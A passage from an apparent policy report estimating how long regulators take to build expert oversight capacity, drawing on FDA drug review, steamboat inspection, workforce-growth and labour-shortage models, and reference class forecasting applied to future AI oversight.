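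It is less certain how much of the improvement came from the fees. Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003) reported on a study by researchers at Michigan and Harvard, who examined whether the source of the FDA's money mattered. They found that approvals sped up as staff increased, whoever paid, and concluded that the fee programme had made no difference. The fees could still have helped by paying for more staff. But approval times had also begun to fall before 1992. Drugs whose makers applied in 1987 took an average of 33 months to win approval, while those from 1992 took 19, although the FDA finished many of the later reviews after the fees had started.

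The agency's number of applications was also fairly steady. It reviewed 121 applications for new drugs and biologics in 1998 and 101 in 2001. Much of the reviewers' additional work was meeting with companies to advise them before they applied. The agency scheduled 1,361 of these meetings in 2001 because it had promised quicker access to its staff when Congress renewed the fees in 1997.

Much of the growth in drug review staff came from moving posts within the FDA. Between 1992 and 2000, staff outside drug review fell from 7,736 to 6,571, while the agency's total hardly changed. The FDA had to protect its spending on drug review or lose the fees, and Congress had not given it enough to cover federal pay rises, so it cut elsewhere. Inspections of medical device manufacturers decreased. A forecaster who looked only at drug review would overestimate how quickly the agency as a whole gained capacity.

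### Did faster review cost lives?

Critics feared that reviewers working to a deadline would approve dangerous drugs. GAO found that companies had withdrawn for safety reasons 1.56 per cent of the drugs approved from 1993 to 1996, but 5.34 per cent of those approved from 1997 to 2000. The FDA objected that there were too few withdrawals to compare four-year periods. Between the eight years before the law and the eight years after it, the rate rose only from 3.10 to 3.47 per cent, which could easily be chance.

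Better evidence comes from the timing of decisions. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that approvals clustered just before the deadlines and that drugs approved then went on to have more safety problems. Carpenter had to correct the figures in an earlier study after the FDA found errors. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, after the correction, 15 per cent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline (about thirteen) had severe safety problems, compared with 5 per cent in the comparison group. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed the 2012 analysis in *Time Enough for Safety*. Drugs with doubtful evidence may also take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often, which could explain the link even if deadlines don't make reviewers careless.

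The benefits of earlier access to good drugs may have outweighed any harm from deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* that faster review saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that at most about 56,000 years were lost to drugs that companies later withdrew.

That limit looks much too low if one includes the highest estimates of harm from a single drug, the painkiller Vioxx, which the FDA approved in 1999 and its maker withdrew in 2004. The economists had relied on voluntary reports to the agency, and most side effects go unreported. In a 2005 study in *The Lancet*, David Graham and colleagues instead used patients' medical records and estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44 per cent of these were fatal and each death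 took away about 16 years of life, the lower figure implies some 627,000 lost years, twice the highest estimate of the gain. An FDA official dismissed Graham's numbers as based on a model built on assumptions. No one can show that a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market.

The evidence for a gain in speed is stronger than the evidence for any particular loss of safety. If safety did suffer, the deadlines are a more likely cause than the extra reviewers, and a legislature could in principle fund the reviewers without imposing the deadlines.

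Giving up the companies' money would be harder. By 2016, fees paid for 65 per cent of the human drugs programme and 3,351 of its staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*. The FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry every five years, and the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* notes that the next agreements are due in Congress by 15 January 2027. If Congress did not renew the fees, the FDA would lose most of the programme's income.

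### Steam boilers

Robert Fulton's steamboat began running on the Hudson in 1807, and within a decade boiler explosions were killing passengers. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in July 1838, ten weeks after all four boilers of the *Moselle* blew up at Cincinnati and left about 150 people dead or missing.

The law required federal judges to appoint inspectors, who had to check that boilers were safe and lifeboats "suitable", but it defined neither word. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 note in the *Washington University Law Review*, blames this partly on Congress's lack of expertise. Lack of expertise can't be the whole explanation, because the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia had already studied boiler explosions with federal money and sent Congress detailed proposals in 1836.

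Judges then struggled to find inspectors. The law barred anyone with a financial interest in building steamboats, and most people who knew about boilers had one. Some inspectors had doubtful credentials, and each inspector decided alone what counted as safe. In July 1852 fire destroyed the *Henry Clay* on the Hudson, killing at least 70 people. The boat had been carrying about 500 passengers and only two lifeboats. An inspector had presumably approved this, since the surviving officers were not convicted of sailing without a licence.

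Thirty-three days later Congress passed a much more detailed law. Inspectors now had to test boilers with water under pressure, and pilots and engineers needed licences. Enforcement remained local. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, which had a badly patched boiler, exploded near Memphis with more than 2,400 people on board, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prisons. More than 1,700 died. The repair had broken the 1852 law, so the next reform dealt with enforcement. In 1871 Congress created a central Steamboat Inspection Service with uniform qualifications for inspectors.

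Steamboats therefore came under a binding duty after 31 years, usable standards after 45 and a central inspectorate after 64. The duty achieved little until the standards existed.

Boilers on land took longer still, because the federal steamboat laws did not cover them. Massachusetts introduced construction rules in 1907, two years after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national code in 1915, and states gradually wrote it into law. By then a century had passed since the first steamboat explosions. Boilers were scattered across thousands of boats and factories, independent experts were scarce, and Congress usually acted only after newspapers reported a disaster.

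### Medicine's seventeen years

The claim that medical research takes 17 years to reach practice is much less well supported than its popularity suggests. People who write about slow professions often repeat it, and it is appealing as a base rate because doctors are educated, well funded and presumably keen to help their patients.

The best-known estimate of how long medical research takes to reach patients comes from Balas and Boren (2000), who added together average times for successive stages. Researchers needed about a year to get a study published, and several more years passed before it appeared in reviews and textbooks. For the last stage, Balas and Boren looked at nine procedures, such as flu vaccination and mammography, whose use had grown by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year. At that rate, a procedure takes 15.6 years to reach half of the eligible patients. Subtracting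 the years already counted for publication and textbooks leaves about nine, which brings the total to roughly 17. That total depends on their choice of half as the endpoint. At the same growth rate, choosing 80 per cent would have added more than nine years.

Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, looked for every study that had measured delays in medical research and found 23. Few were comparable, because some measured from a discovery and others from a publication or a grant, and they also used different endpoints, such as a clinical guideline or the sale of a product. Three of them arrived at 17 years but measured different parts of the process, so their agreement is a coincidence. The review concluded that researchers first needed to agree on definitions, and noted that some delay is useful because it gives people time to test whether a treatment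 is safe.

Even if the 17-year figure were well measured, it would describe how long practitioners take to adopt something new, whereas an overseer has to judge other people's use of it. The studies also tend to trace treatments that eventually succeeded, so they leave out those that doctors should have adopted but never did.

### Two systematic searches

Choosing cases by reputation, as this report does, invites bias, and two groups of researchers have tried to avoid this. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, scored US federal agencies on five variables to find those most comparable to a future AI regulator.

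| Variable | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|
| Intensiveness | Number of binding terms, such as "shall" and "must", in the agency's regulations |
| Expertise | Share of employees with a doctorate |
| Enforcement | Number and size of fines on companies now in the S&P 500 |
| Risk assessment | How often the regulations use terms for assessing risk |
| Uncertainty assessment | How often the regulations use terms for assessing uncertainty |

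They had planned a sixth variable, for rare but catastrophic risks, but dropped it because they could not measure it validly. The Environmental Protection Agency came first, with a combined score nearly twice that of the Federal Reserve, which came second. Several other financial regulators, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the FDA were also in the top 5 per cent.

The researchers acknowledge that their measures are crude. The FDA scored zero for uncertainty assessment, although most of a drug reviewer's job is judging uncertain evidence. The agency also rarely relies on fines, because it can make a company stop selling a product. Five expert interviews broadly supported the rankings, but this is only a limited check.

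Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes, eight in the United States and one, for large online platforms, in the European Union. They picked important sectors with rapid innovation, including aviation, medical software, accounting and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Government bodies did more of the auditing themselves where the possible harm was severe or uncertain, the information was sensitive, claims were expensive to verify, and a few firms dominated the market. Where those conditions were weaker, private auditors did most of it under public supervision.

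The researchers' counts of public staff varied accordingly, from about 1,800 for aviation and 1,200 for medical devices to no more than about 30 for accounting. They then scaled each regime's staff to the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024, about $25 billion. The 40 people in nuclear cybersecurity became 1,250 to 2,000, and the 1,200 in medical devices became 100 to 200. From this, they suggested that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of people to audit advanced AI. Estimates that far apart give only a rough idea of the scale, and the researchers present them as a first approximation.

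Neither search gives a typical lag, because both describe agencies as they are now and don't record how long they took to become competent. Stein and colleagues also did not measure whether the audits worked. Looking only at today's agencies also hides past delays. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission is in the 99th percentile of Anderson-Samways and colleagues' ranking, though it had no authority over most swaps until 2010. The Coast Guard, which eventually took over steamboat inspection, is in the 96th.

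### What the faster cases share

All three faster cases began with people who already understood the technology. Berg's colleagues had invented it, the Atomic Energy Commission inherited its scientists from the bomb project, and the FDA had reviewed drugs for half a century. Each of the other advantages applied to only some of the cases. Drug review had dedicated money, NIH could require grant recipients to follow its rules, and only the biologists paused their research. Nuclear inspectors had few sites to check, and drug reviewers had only a hundred or so major applications a year.

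| Case | Clock starts | Milestone reached | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | First experiments, 1973 | Binding duty for NIH-funded institutions, 1976 | 3 years |
| Nuclear power | First reactor, 1942 | Dedicated specialists, 1947 | 5 years |
| Nuclear power | First reactor, 1942 | Binding duty on private reactors, 1954 | 12 years |
| Drug review | Fee law, 1992 | Median time for standard drugs roughly halved, 2001 | 9 years |
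| Steamboats | Fulton's steamboat, 1807 | Binding duty, 1838 | 31 years |
| Steamboats | Fulton's steamboat, 1807 | Detailed standards, 1852 | 45 years |

These advantages also help explain the three main cases. Police forces had none of them when phones began to arrive. Derivatives supervisors had specialists and few major dealers to watch, but lacked authority over many of those dealers. DNA laboratories had trained scientists and federal money, but their caseload kept growing, whereas the FDA's extra reviewers faced about the same number of applications each year. Money seems to close a gap only when the workload does not outgrow the capacity the money adds.

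So the three main cases do not look like exceptional failures. Bank supervisors took 12 years to produce written standards and digital forensics took 16, both slower than the biologists but far quicker than the steamboat inspectors. But the choice of cases probably exaggerates how long specialists and rules take to appear, since a forecaster who had started with recombinant DNA and nuclear power would have expected both within about a decade.

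It has less effect on the last milestone, adequate capacity. Of the faster cases, only drug review offers good evidence of reaching that milestone. The FDA says it met its review goals for new applications every year from the start of the fees to 2004. NIH relaxed its rules before anyone could tell whether capacity was adequate, and nuclear regulators fell behind in the 1960s despite their early start. The nine years in the table for drug review cover only the time the FDA, by then a mature agency, took to speed up once it had money. They exclude the 54 years it had already spent learning to review drugs.

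## Why an expert workforce grows slowly

A legislature can fund a new post with one vote, but whoever fills it needs an education and then practice alongside someone who already does the job well. Even with guaranteed funding after 1992, the FDA increased its drug review staff by less than 8 per cent a year, and DNA laboratories increased theirs by about 10 per cent a year at best in the late 1990s.

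### How fast a profession can train itself

Schooling takes longest but is the easiest stage to expand, because one lecturer can teach a hundred students at once. An American engineering degree takes four years and a doctorate several more. The National Research Council's *Forecasting Demand and Supply of Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (2000) reports that more than 80 per cent of new biology PhDs then went on to postdoctoral study. Universities can still produce many more graduates when jobs appear. *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets* reports that the yearly number of American petroleum engineering graduates quadrupled between 2003 and 2013, after oil companies sharply increased hiring and starting pay in the early 2000s. That is growth of about 15 per cent a year.

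Supervised practice is harder to expand. A new bank examiner learns to judge a pricing model by working through real ones with an experienced colleague. That colleague also has their own examinations to finish and can closely supervise only one or two trainees.

In a simple model, each expert trains m newcomers at a time, training takes T years, and a share a of the experts leaves each year. Each expert then produces m/T new experts a year, so the workforce's annual growth rate is at most about m/T − a. If every expert trains one person at a time, training takes three years and 10 per cent of experts leave annually, the limit is 1/3 − 0.10, or about 23 per cent a year. At that rate, the workforce would double in a little over three years. These numbers are illustrative, and the table shows what happens when one of them changes.

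| Change to the example | Maximum yearly growth | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 3.3 |
| Each expert trains two people at a time | 57% | 1.5 |
| Training takes 18 months | 57% | 1.5 |
| Only half the experts train anyone | 7% | 10.7 |
| 5% of staff leave each year | 28% | 2.8 |
| 20% of staff leave each year | 13% | 5.5 |
| Each training place stands empty for six months before someone fills it | 19% | 4.1 |

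A profession's growth depends most on how many trainees each expert takes and how long training lasts. Doubling the number of trainees per expert has the same effect as halving the training time, and either adds far more growth than halving departures. When few experts teach, however, departures determine whether the profession grows or shrinks. If only half the experts teach, each with one trainee at a time, and training takes four years, new entrants add 12.5 per cent a year, so the profession shrinks if more than one in eight experts leave each year.

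Slow hiring limits growth in the same way as longer training. While an employer advertises a post, interviews candidates, checks their backgrounds and agrees a salary, an expert who could be teaching has nobody to teach. In the example, a six-month gap before each trainee starts lowers growth by about 5 percentage points, almost as much as a rise in departures from 10 to 15 per cent.

Actual growth would be lower than the formula gives, because the people who qualify this year began training when there were fewer experts to teach them. If 100 experts take on 100 trainees on the same day, 73 of the experts will remain three years later, when the trainees qualify. The total will then be 173, which is equivalent to growth of 20 per cent a year.

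Training also takes experts away from oversight. If a trainee takes a fifth of an expert's week, an agency with 100 experts, each training one person, loses the work of 20 experts until the trainees become useful. An agency with a backlog can complete more cases this year by cancelling its training, but it will then have fewer experts in three years.

### Skill that people cannot learn from a manual

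Supervised practice would matter less if experts could write down what they know. The sociologist Harry Collins studied a case in which they tried. Around 1970, physicists in several countries wanted to copy a new gas laser, the TEA laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had first operated in 1968 and kept secret for two years. In *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins put the cost of this modest device at £500 to £2,000 and noted that someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

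Journals described the laser well, but nobody got one to work without first spending time in a laboratory that had a working one, Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). People who worked only from articles built lasers that looked right but produced no beam. One reason was the length of the wire between the capacitor, a heavy electrical component, and the laser's top electrode. A physicist with only a circuit diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. A visitor to a working laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode. Advice from a go-between who had never built the laser was not enough either.

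Collins calls this kind of skill *tacit knowledge*. People acquire it by working together and often cannot put all of it into words. Lacking it can delay even well-equipped specialists. Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of the quality of sapphire crystals, and *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) attributes the delay partly to a lack of tacit knowledge.

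Overseers who work with software should have an easier time in one respect, since a copied program is identical to the original, while a rebuilt device can fail because a wire is the wrong length. The judgment needed to decide what to test, and to notice when a result looks too good, is harder to teach. The laboratory's mistake in *Castro* was a failure of this judgment.

A profession has to settle what good work looks like before it can train people to do it, and in a new field this can be hard. Anyone who built the laser could tell that it worked, because the beam could make a laboratory wall smoke. But when Collins studied the search for gravitational waves, the physicists disagreed about whether any of their detectors worked, so an outsider could not tell who had mastered the technique. Geneticists also had to settle what counted as good work in DNA statistics before they could train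 people in it.

### Why higher pay does not end a shortage at once

American employers complained of a shortage of engineers and scientists for much of the 1950s. In elementary economics, such a shortage should end on its own, because competition for experts raises their pay, which draws more people into the field and leads some employers to manage with fewer. Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, explained how a shortage could last even while pay was rising, because demand kept growing before pay could catch up.

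The mathematics is in a companion paper, Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*. It assumes that pay rises in proportion to the number of unfilled posts. If demand then grows steadily from a point where every post is filled, the shortage grows towards a fixed size and stays there. For a single occupation, that size is

shortage = e ÷ (k × s)

where e is the number of posts that rising demand adds each year, k is how much pay rises in a year for each unfilled post, and s is how many unfilled posts disappear for each extra dollar of pay, because people enter the field or employers cut back.

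Suppose demand for AI auditors grows by 100 posts a year, every $1,000 of extra pay removes 20 unfilled posts, and employers raise pay by $25 a year for each unfilled post. The shortage settles at 200 posts, because pay then rises by $5,000 a year, which removes as many unfilled posts as new demand adds. Pay stays $10,000 below the level that would fill every post. If employers instead raised pay by $50 a year for each unfilled post, the shortage would settle at 100 posts, and pay would still rise by $5,000 a year.

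Arrow's full model covers many related occupations, and pay rises even in those where demand has not changed. Employers who cannot find a physicist may hire a mathematician, so mathematicians' pay rises too. A regulator that needs statisticians could therefore face rising salaries because of demand for AI engineers, even if it never planned to hire any.

According to Köllő, Nagy and Tóth in *How to Define Labour Shortage*, Arrow and Capron attributed the labour market's slow reaction to institutional arrangements and long-term contracts. For example, an employer cannot easily offer a newcomer more than existing staff earn without raising everyone's pay. Arrow and Capron thought that extremely rapid growth in demand had caused the engineering shortage and that slow adjustment had prolonged it.

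Other economists doubted that there was a shortage. In 1957 Blank and Stigler had looked at engineers' relative pay and concluded that supply had grown faster than demand since 1929. Köllő and colleagues also warn that complaints of a shortage often come from firms that pay less than the market rate. When an agency cannot fill its posts, the cause may therefore be its own low salaries rather than a lack of qualified people. The remedy for low salaries is higher pay, which attracts experts from elsewhere, while a general shortage requires more training.

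Employers can also fill posts by lowering their standards. The National Research Council lists using less qualified staff as one way a labour market adjusts when substitutes are slow to appear, which can lead to more errors and more need for supervision. It also describes a better option, training technicians to take over part of a scarce specialist's work. A count of filled posts does not show whether an agency has lowered its standards or trained technicians.

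### Shortages that turn into gluts

Arrow's equations let supply respond to pay immediately, but a student who chooses engineering today graduates in four years. Freeman (1976), in *A cobweb model of the supply and starting salary of new engineers*, built a model around that delay and applied it to the American market from 1948 to 1972. The National Academies' *Cobweb Model of the Engineering Labor Market* explains how it works:

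1. Demand jumps, as it did when the United States founded NASA in 1958. There are no extra engineers yet, so pay rises steeply and employers complain of a shortage.
2. High pay attracts many students into engineering.
3. They all graduate about four years later. Employers will take on that many engineers only at lower pay, and people begin to talk of a glut.
4. Low pay puts off the next students, which produces another shortage four years after that.

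The swings shrink until supply and demand balance. On a graph of pay against the number of engineers, they trace a cobweb. Immigration shortens the cycle, because an engineer from abroad can arrive within about a year. Syverson repeated Freeman's analysis and extended it to 1986, and the model closely matched engineering enrolments.

Freeman's cobweb model assumes that students are rather short-sighted and choose a career by today's pay, even though everyone else can see the same salaries. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, tested a model in which students try to forecast demand. If many people are already studying engineering, for instance, an applicant expects a crowded market and may choose another field. This model fitted the American data reasonably well. Enrolment was remarkably sensitive to career prospects, and forward-looking students should make the swings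 milder than the cobweb model implies.

Ryoo and Rosen concluded that governments should not subsidise technical training ahead of demand unless they can forecast the market better than the people in it. That advice applies less well to overseers. Students can see what companies pay, but the demand for inspectors depends on laws not yet passed, which the legislature may well know more about than students do. The findings are also based on engineers with first degrees. At a workshop where Rosen presented an earlier version, participants pointed out that doctorates involve much longer delays and that turning points show up in the data only years after they happen.

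Neither model includes a limit on the supply of teachers, whom employers also want to hire when their subject is in demand. Arrow, Capron and Armen Alchian recommended in a 1958 RAND study that teachers be paid according to the scarcity of their specialty, as summarized in the abstract in Porch (1967), *Economics Department Publications, 1948-1962*. If companies hire away the people who would have trained the next class, a boom reduces m just when the profession needs it to rise.

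### Public pay and departures to industry

Public bodies are at a particular disadvantage in Arrow's model because many have fixed pay scales. They can barely raise salaries to fill empty posts, while companies do raise theirs, so the gap widens. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, reports that regulators struggle to recruit AI specialists because private employers pay more, but it does not measure the difference. British police forces lost digital examiners to private firms for the same reason.

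Losing people straight after training is especially expensive. If a third of newly qualified experts in the earlier example left for industry at once, on top of the usual 10 per cent of staff, maximum growth would fall from 23 to 12 per cent a year, although the agency would still have paid for all the training.

Governments can make staff wait before they join a company they oversaw, but von Knebel notes that such cooling-off periods may also deter good applicants by limiting their later job options. The evidence on whether moving to industry corrupts regulators is mixed. Some studies find that companies prefer to hire officials who were tougher than average, which gives officials a reason to become competent and strict. Others find that commissioners who later join industry become friendlier to it in their last year in office.

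Secondments bring in experts temporarily, so employers don't have to match their pay permanently. Canada's exchange programme aims to bring 50 outside leaders from technology, finance, science and other fields into the public service. Such experts add more if they train staff who can then teach others, because an expert who spends the secondment on casework takes the skill away when they leave.

Another proposal would move much of the checking outside government. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that a central regulator is unlikely to adapt fast enough. He suggests that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify AI developers who opt in. These bodies could pay market salaries and hire quickly, but they would still compete for the same specialists, and the government would need some of its own to tell a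 careful certifier from a lax one.

### The AI institutes' early recruits

Britain and the United States have shown that a public body can attract leading AI specialists quickly. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and within months had recruited Geoffrey Irving, a senior safety researcher at Google DeepMind, as research director. In April 2024 the American institute appointed Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety. Both institutes hired existing experts instead of waiting for new ones to be trained, and they could offer an unusual mission as well as a salary.

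The growth formula leaves out the hiring of experts trained elsewhere. An agency that recruits ten trained outsiders a year for every hundred experts it has can grow 10 percentage points faster than its own training allows, and a new body can start almost entirely with outsiders. But each recruit leaves a vacancy elsewhere, so the total number of experts stays the same. A small institute can fill its posts this way. If courts, police forces and dozens of regulators all tried it at once, they would compete for the same people, and the limit of m/T − a would apply to the profession as a whole.

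## From a handful of cases to a base rate

The lags in the earlier cases range from zero to more than sixty years, so a forecaster who picks one case can defend almost any prediction. Reference class forecasting uses all the cases at once. It grew out of research into why people expect to finish projects sooner than they do.

### Choose a class, find its distribution, adjust

A publisher who has just read a new novel knows its plot and style, and may also know how many copies such novels usually sell. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, observed that people in this position rely on the details of the case, even when these are scanty, and neglect the record of similar cases. The two psychologists proposed a correction in five steps:

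1. Choose a reference class, such as novels of the same type.
2. Find how sales vary within it. Suppose the average is 4,000 copies.
3. Make an intuitive estimate for this book, say 12,000.
4. Judge how well such estimates predict sales. If the publisher could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80 per cent of the time, the score is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. Pure guessing would score zero.
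5. Move the estimate towards the average: 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800.

A publisher with no ability to tell good sellers from bad ones should predict 4,000 for every book.

Kahneman later called a forecast based on the record of similar cases the "outside view", and one based on the details of the plan the "inside view". In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) retells how Kahneman learned the difference. Kahneman's team, which was writing a school curriculum in Israel, expected to need between 18 and 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40 per cent had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team finished eight years later.

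Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure for the British government. For roads, it used the cost overruns of 172 completed projects. A planner who accepts an even chance of going over budget adds 15 per cent to the estimate. One who accepts only a 20 per cent chance adds 32 per cent, so a motorway estimated at £100 million gets a budget of £132 million. Planners may add less only if they have evidence that they estimate costs better than their predecessors.

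### Does the method improve forecasts?

Kahneman and Tversky admitted in 1977 that nobody had systematically evaluated their method. Britain made it compulsory for large public projects in 2003, which made a test possible. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found an average overrun of 5 per cent in 39 British transport projects approved after that, compared with 38 per cent in an earlier government study of 50 large projects. Sixty-two per cent of the 39 projects stayed within budgets meant to be enough half the time. In the United States, which had not adopted the method, 53 per cent of 68 projects stayed within budgets meant to be enough 70 per cent of the time.

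Some of that improvement is automatic, because a larger budget is harder to exceed. The earlier British figures also covered many kinds of public project, and Park counted only completed projects, which leaves out some of the worst. The method corrected the average much better than it predicted individual projects. Even after 2003, British projects ranged from 58 per cent under budget to 176 per cent over.

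Other evidence is mixed but mostly favourable. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared the method with the usual techniques on real project data and found that it forecast both cost and time most accurately. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 papers, adds that this advantage appeared only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. It also describes a long study of a Danish public megaproject in which the method did not help, because the estimators had interests of their own.

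In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked four language models from 2024 to forecast 100 events. Telling the models to start from the frequency of similar events reduced their errors slightly, but the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

Someone forecasting AI oversight has far fewer precedents to draw on than someone planning a road. Flyvbjerg concedes that choosing a reference class is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies. One study in Cantarelli and colleagues' review used only nine American nuclear plants to forecast the cost of dismantling others, and conventional methods sometimes did better than reference class forecasting in that case.

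### The lags in one table

The table gives the year of each milestone, with the lag from first consequential use in brackets. A plus sign marks a censored case, for which only a minimum lag is known.

| Case | First use | Dedicated specialists | Agreed standards | Binding duty | Adequate capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA evidence | 1987 | 1987 (0) | 1989 (2) | 1998 (11) | Not shown by 2017 (30+) |
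| Digital forensics | 1984 US, 1985 UK | Starts the clock | 2000 (16) | 2023 (38) | Not shown by 2026 (41+) |
| Derivatives | 1981 | 1994 (13) | 1993 (12) | 2010 (29) | Not shown by 2013 (32+) |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | No date | 1976 (3) | 1976 (3) | Not shown by 1978 (5+) |
| Nuclear power | 1942 | 1947 (5) | No date | 1954 (12) | Not shown by 1970 (28+) |
| Steamboats | 1807 | 1838 (31) | 1852 (45) | 1838 (31) | No figures |
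| Drug review | 1938 | – | – | – | 2001 (63) |
| **Median lag** | | 9 | 12 | 20.5 | See below |
| **Range** | | 0–31 | 2–45 | 3–38 | See below |

Several entries involve a judgment. Digital forensics has no clear first use, so its lags are measured from the first specialist units, and an earlier start would lengthen all of them. Its standards entry is American, while its duty and capacity entries are for England and Wales. The DNA entry is zero because it includes the scientists whom testing laboratories already employed, although defence lawyers had hardly anyone to check those scientists' work. Drug review appears only in the last column because its lag is measured from when the FDA began reviewing drugs. The 17-year figure for medical research is left out because it measures adoption rather than oversight.

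The medians also come from different sets of cases, so the 8.5-year difference between 12 and 20.5 does not measure how long a binding duty takes to follow agreed standards. That gap was 17 years in derivatives and zero in recombinant DNA, while steamboats had the duty 14 years before the standards.

### How much the definitions matter

DNA evidence had agreed standards after 2, 5 or 11 years, depending on whether one counts the working group's guidelines of 1989, the National Research Council's report of 1992 or the FBI's quality standards of 1998. The 1989 guidelines best fit the definition of a standard as a written method that separate organisations share, but they left the dispute over population statistics unsettled. A forecaster who thinks a standard should cover the odds given to a jury would choose a later date.

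This choice makes DNA's lag more than five times as long but leaves the median of the five cases for standards at 12 years, because DNA falls below the median whichever date one picks. The average would rise from 15.6 to 17.4 years.

The date for derivatives matters much more. The table uses 2010, when Congress extended regulation to most of the market. But banks, which did about 70 per cent of the large dealers' business in the early 1990s, had come under a binding capital rule in 1992. Using 1992 instead reduces the lag from 29 years to 11, and the median for a binding duty from 20.5 years to 11.5.

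Applying one standard consistently still leaves open how many users a duty must cover. If the 1992 rule was too narrow because it missed securities firms and insurers, so were the recombinant DNA guidelines, because they missed private companies. Recombinant DNA then becomes a censored case, and the median of the other five lags is 29 years. So the typical lag was about 11.5 years for a duty on most users and about 29 for a duty on nearly all of them. The calculations below use the table's 20.5 years, which falls between the two, but a forecaster should say which kind of duty the forecast is about.

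### What six cases can show

If these cases are a random sample of all the technologies that professions have had to oversee, their range limits where the median of the whole group can plausibly be. The range misses the true median only if every case falls on the same side of it. Each case has a one-in-two chance of falling below the median, so all n cases fall below it with probability (1/2)ⁿ, and all fall above it with the same probability. The range therefore contains the true median with probability 1 − 2 × (1/2)ⁿ.

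For the three main cases, whose lags to a binding duty were 11, 29 and 38 years, that probability is 75 per cent. For all six it is about 97 per cent, but the range widens to between 3 and 38 years. Dropping the shortest and longest lags narrows the range to between 11 and 31 years but lowers the probability to 78 per cent.

A forecast about one new technology is less certain than an estimate of the median. If the new case comes from the same group as the six earlier ones, its lag is equally likely to rank anywhere from shortest to longest among the seven. The chance that it falls between the shortest and longest earlier lags is therefore five in seven, or 71 per cent. With only three earlier cases, the chance is 50 per cent.

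Someone who needs a cautious upper limit can use Wilks' formula, which the study of nine nuclear plants also used. The probability that the longest of n lags exceeds the 80th percentile of all lags is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. For six cases that is 74 per cent, so there is about a one-in-four chance that the longest lag, 38 years, is too short to cover 80 per cent of technologies.

All these probabilities assume that the cases are independent, but the six are not. American federal bodies created the duty in five of them, so a habit of Congress, such as waiting for a disaster before acting, could lengthen several lags at once. Four of the technologies came into use between 1973 and 1987. The FBI helped build both DNA testing and computer forensics, and the working group on digital evidence followed the example of the DNA laboratories. Counting bank derivatives and other derivatives as separate cases would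 make the sample even less independent, since both lags are measured from the same swap in 1981.

Dependence between cases reduces the information in a sample. If the lags had an average correlation of 0.3 with each other, six cases would be worth about 2.4 independent ones, using a standard formula for averages, 6 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.3). The 0.3 is only an illustration, since six cases are too few to measure the correlation. With that correlation, the confidence that the range contains the median would fall from the 97 per cent for six independent cases to somewhere between the 50 per cent for two and the 75 per cent for three.

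Kahneman and Tversky found that people draw almost as much confidence from a small, unreliable sample as from a good one. When people gave ranges they were 98 per cent sure contained the right answer, the answer typically fell outside the range more than a quarter of the time. A forecaster who intuitively narrows a range of 3 to 38 years because it looks too wide to be useful is likely to be overconfident in the same way.

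### Counting the unfinished cases

If the curriculum expert had remembered only the teams that finished, the forecast would have been seven to ten years and would have ignored the two teams in five that never finished. Leaving out unfinished cases similarly makes oversight lags look too short, because long lags are the most likely to be unfinished when someone counts.

The Kaplan–Meier method includes an unfinished case for as long as it was observed. Each time a case reaches the milestone, the forecaster calculates the share of cases still under observation that have not reached it. The product of these shares up to a given year estimates the proportion of all cases that would still be waiting by then.

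We can test this on the table by pretending it is 2000. Four of the six technologies had a binding duty by then. Derivatives had gone 19 years without one that covered most of the market, and digital forensics in England and Wales had gone 15 years without one.

| Years since first use | Cases still under observation | Case reaching a binding duty | Estimated share still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
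| 3 | 6 | Recombinant DNA | 5/6 = 83% |
| 11 | 5 | DNA evidence | 83% × 4/5 = 67% |
| 12 | 4 | Nuclear power | 67% × 3/4 = 50% |
| 31 | 1 | Steamboats | 50% × 0/1 = 0% |

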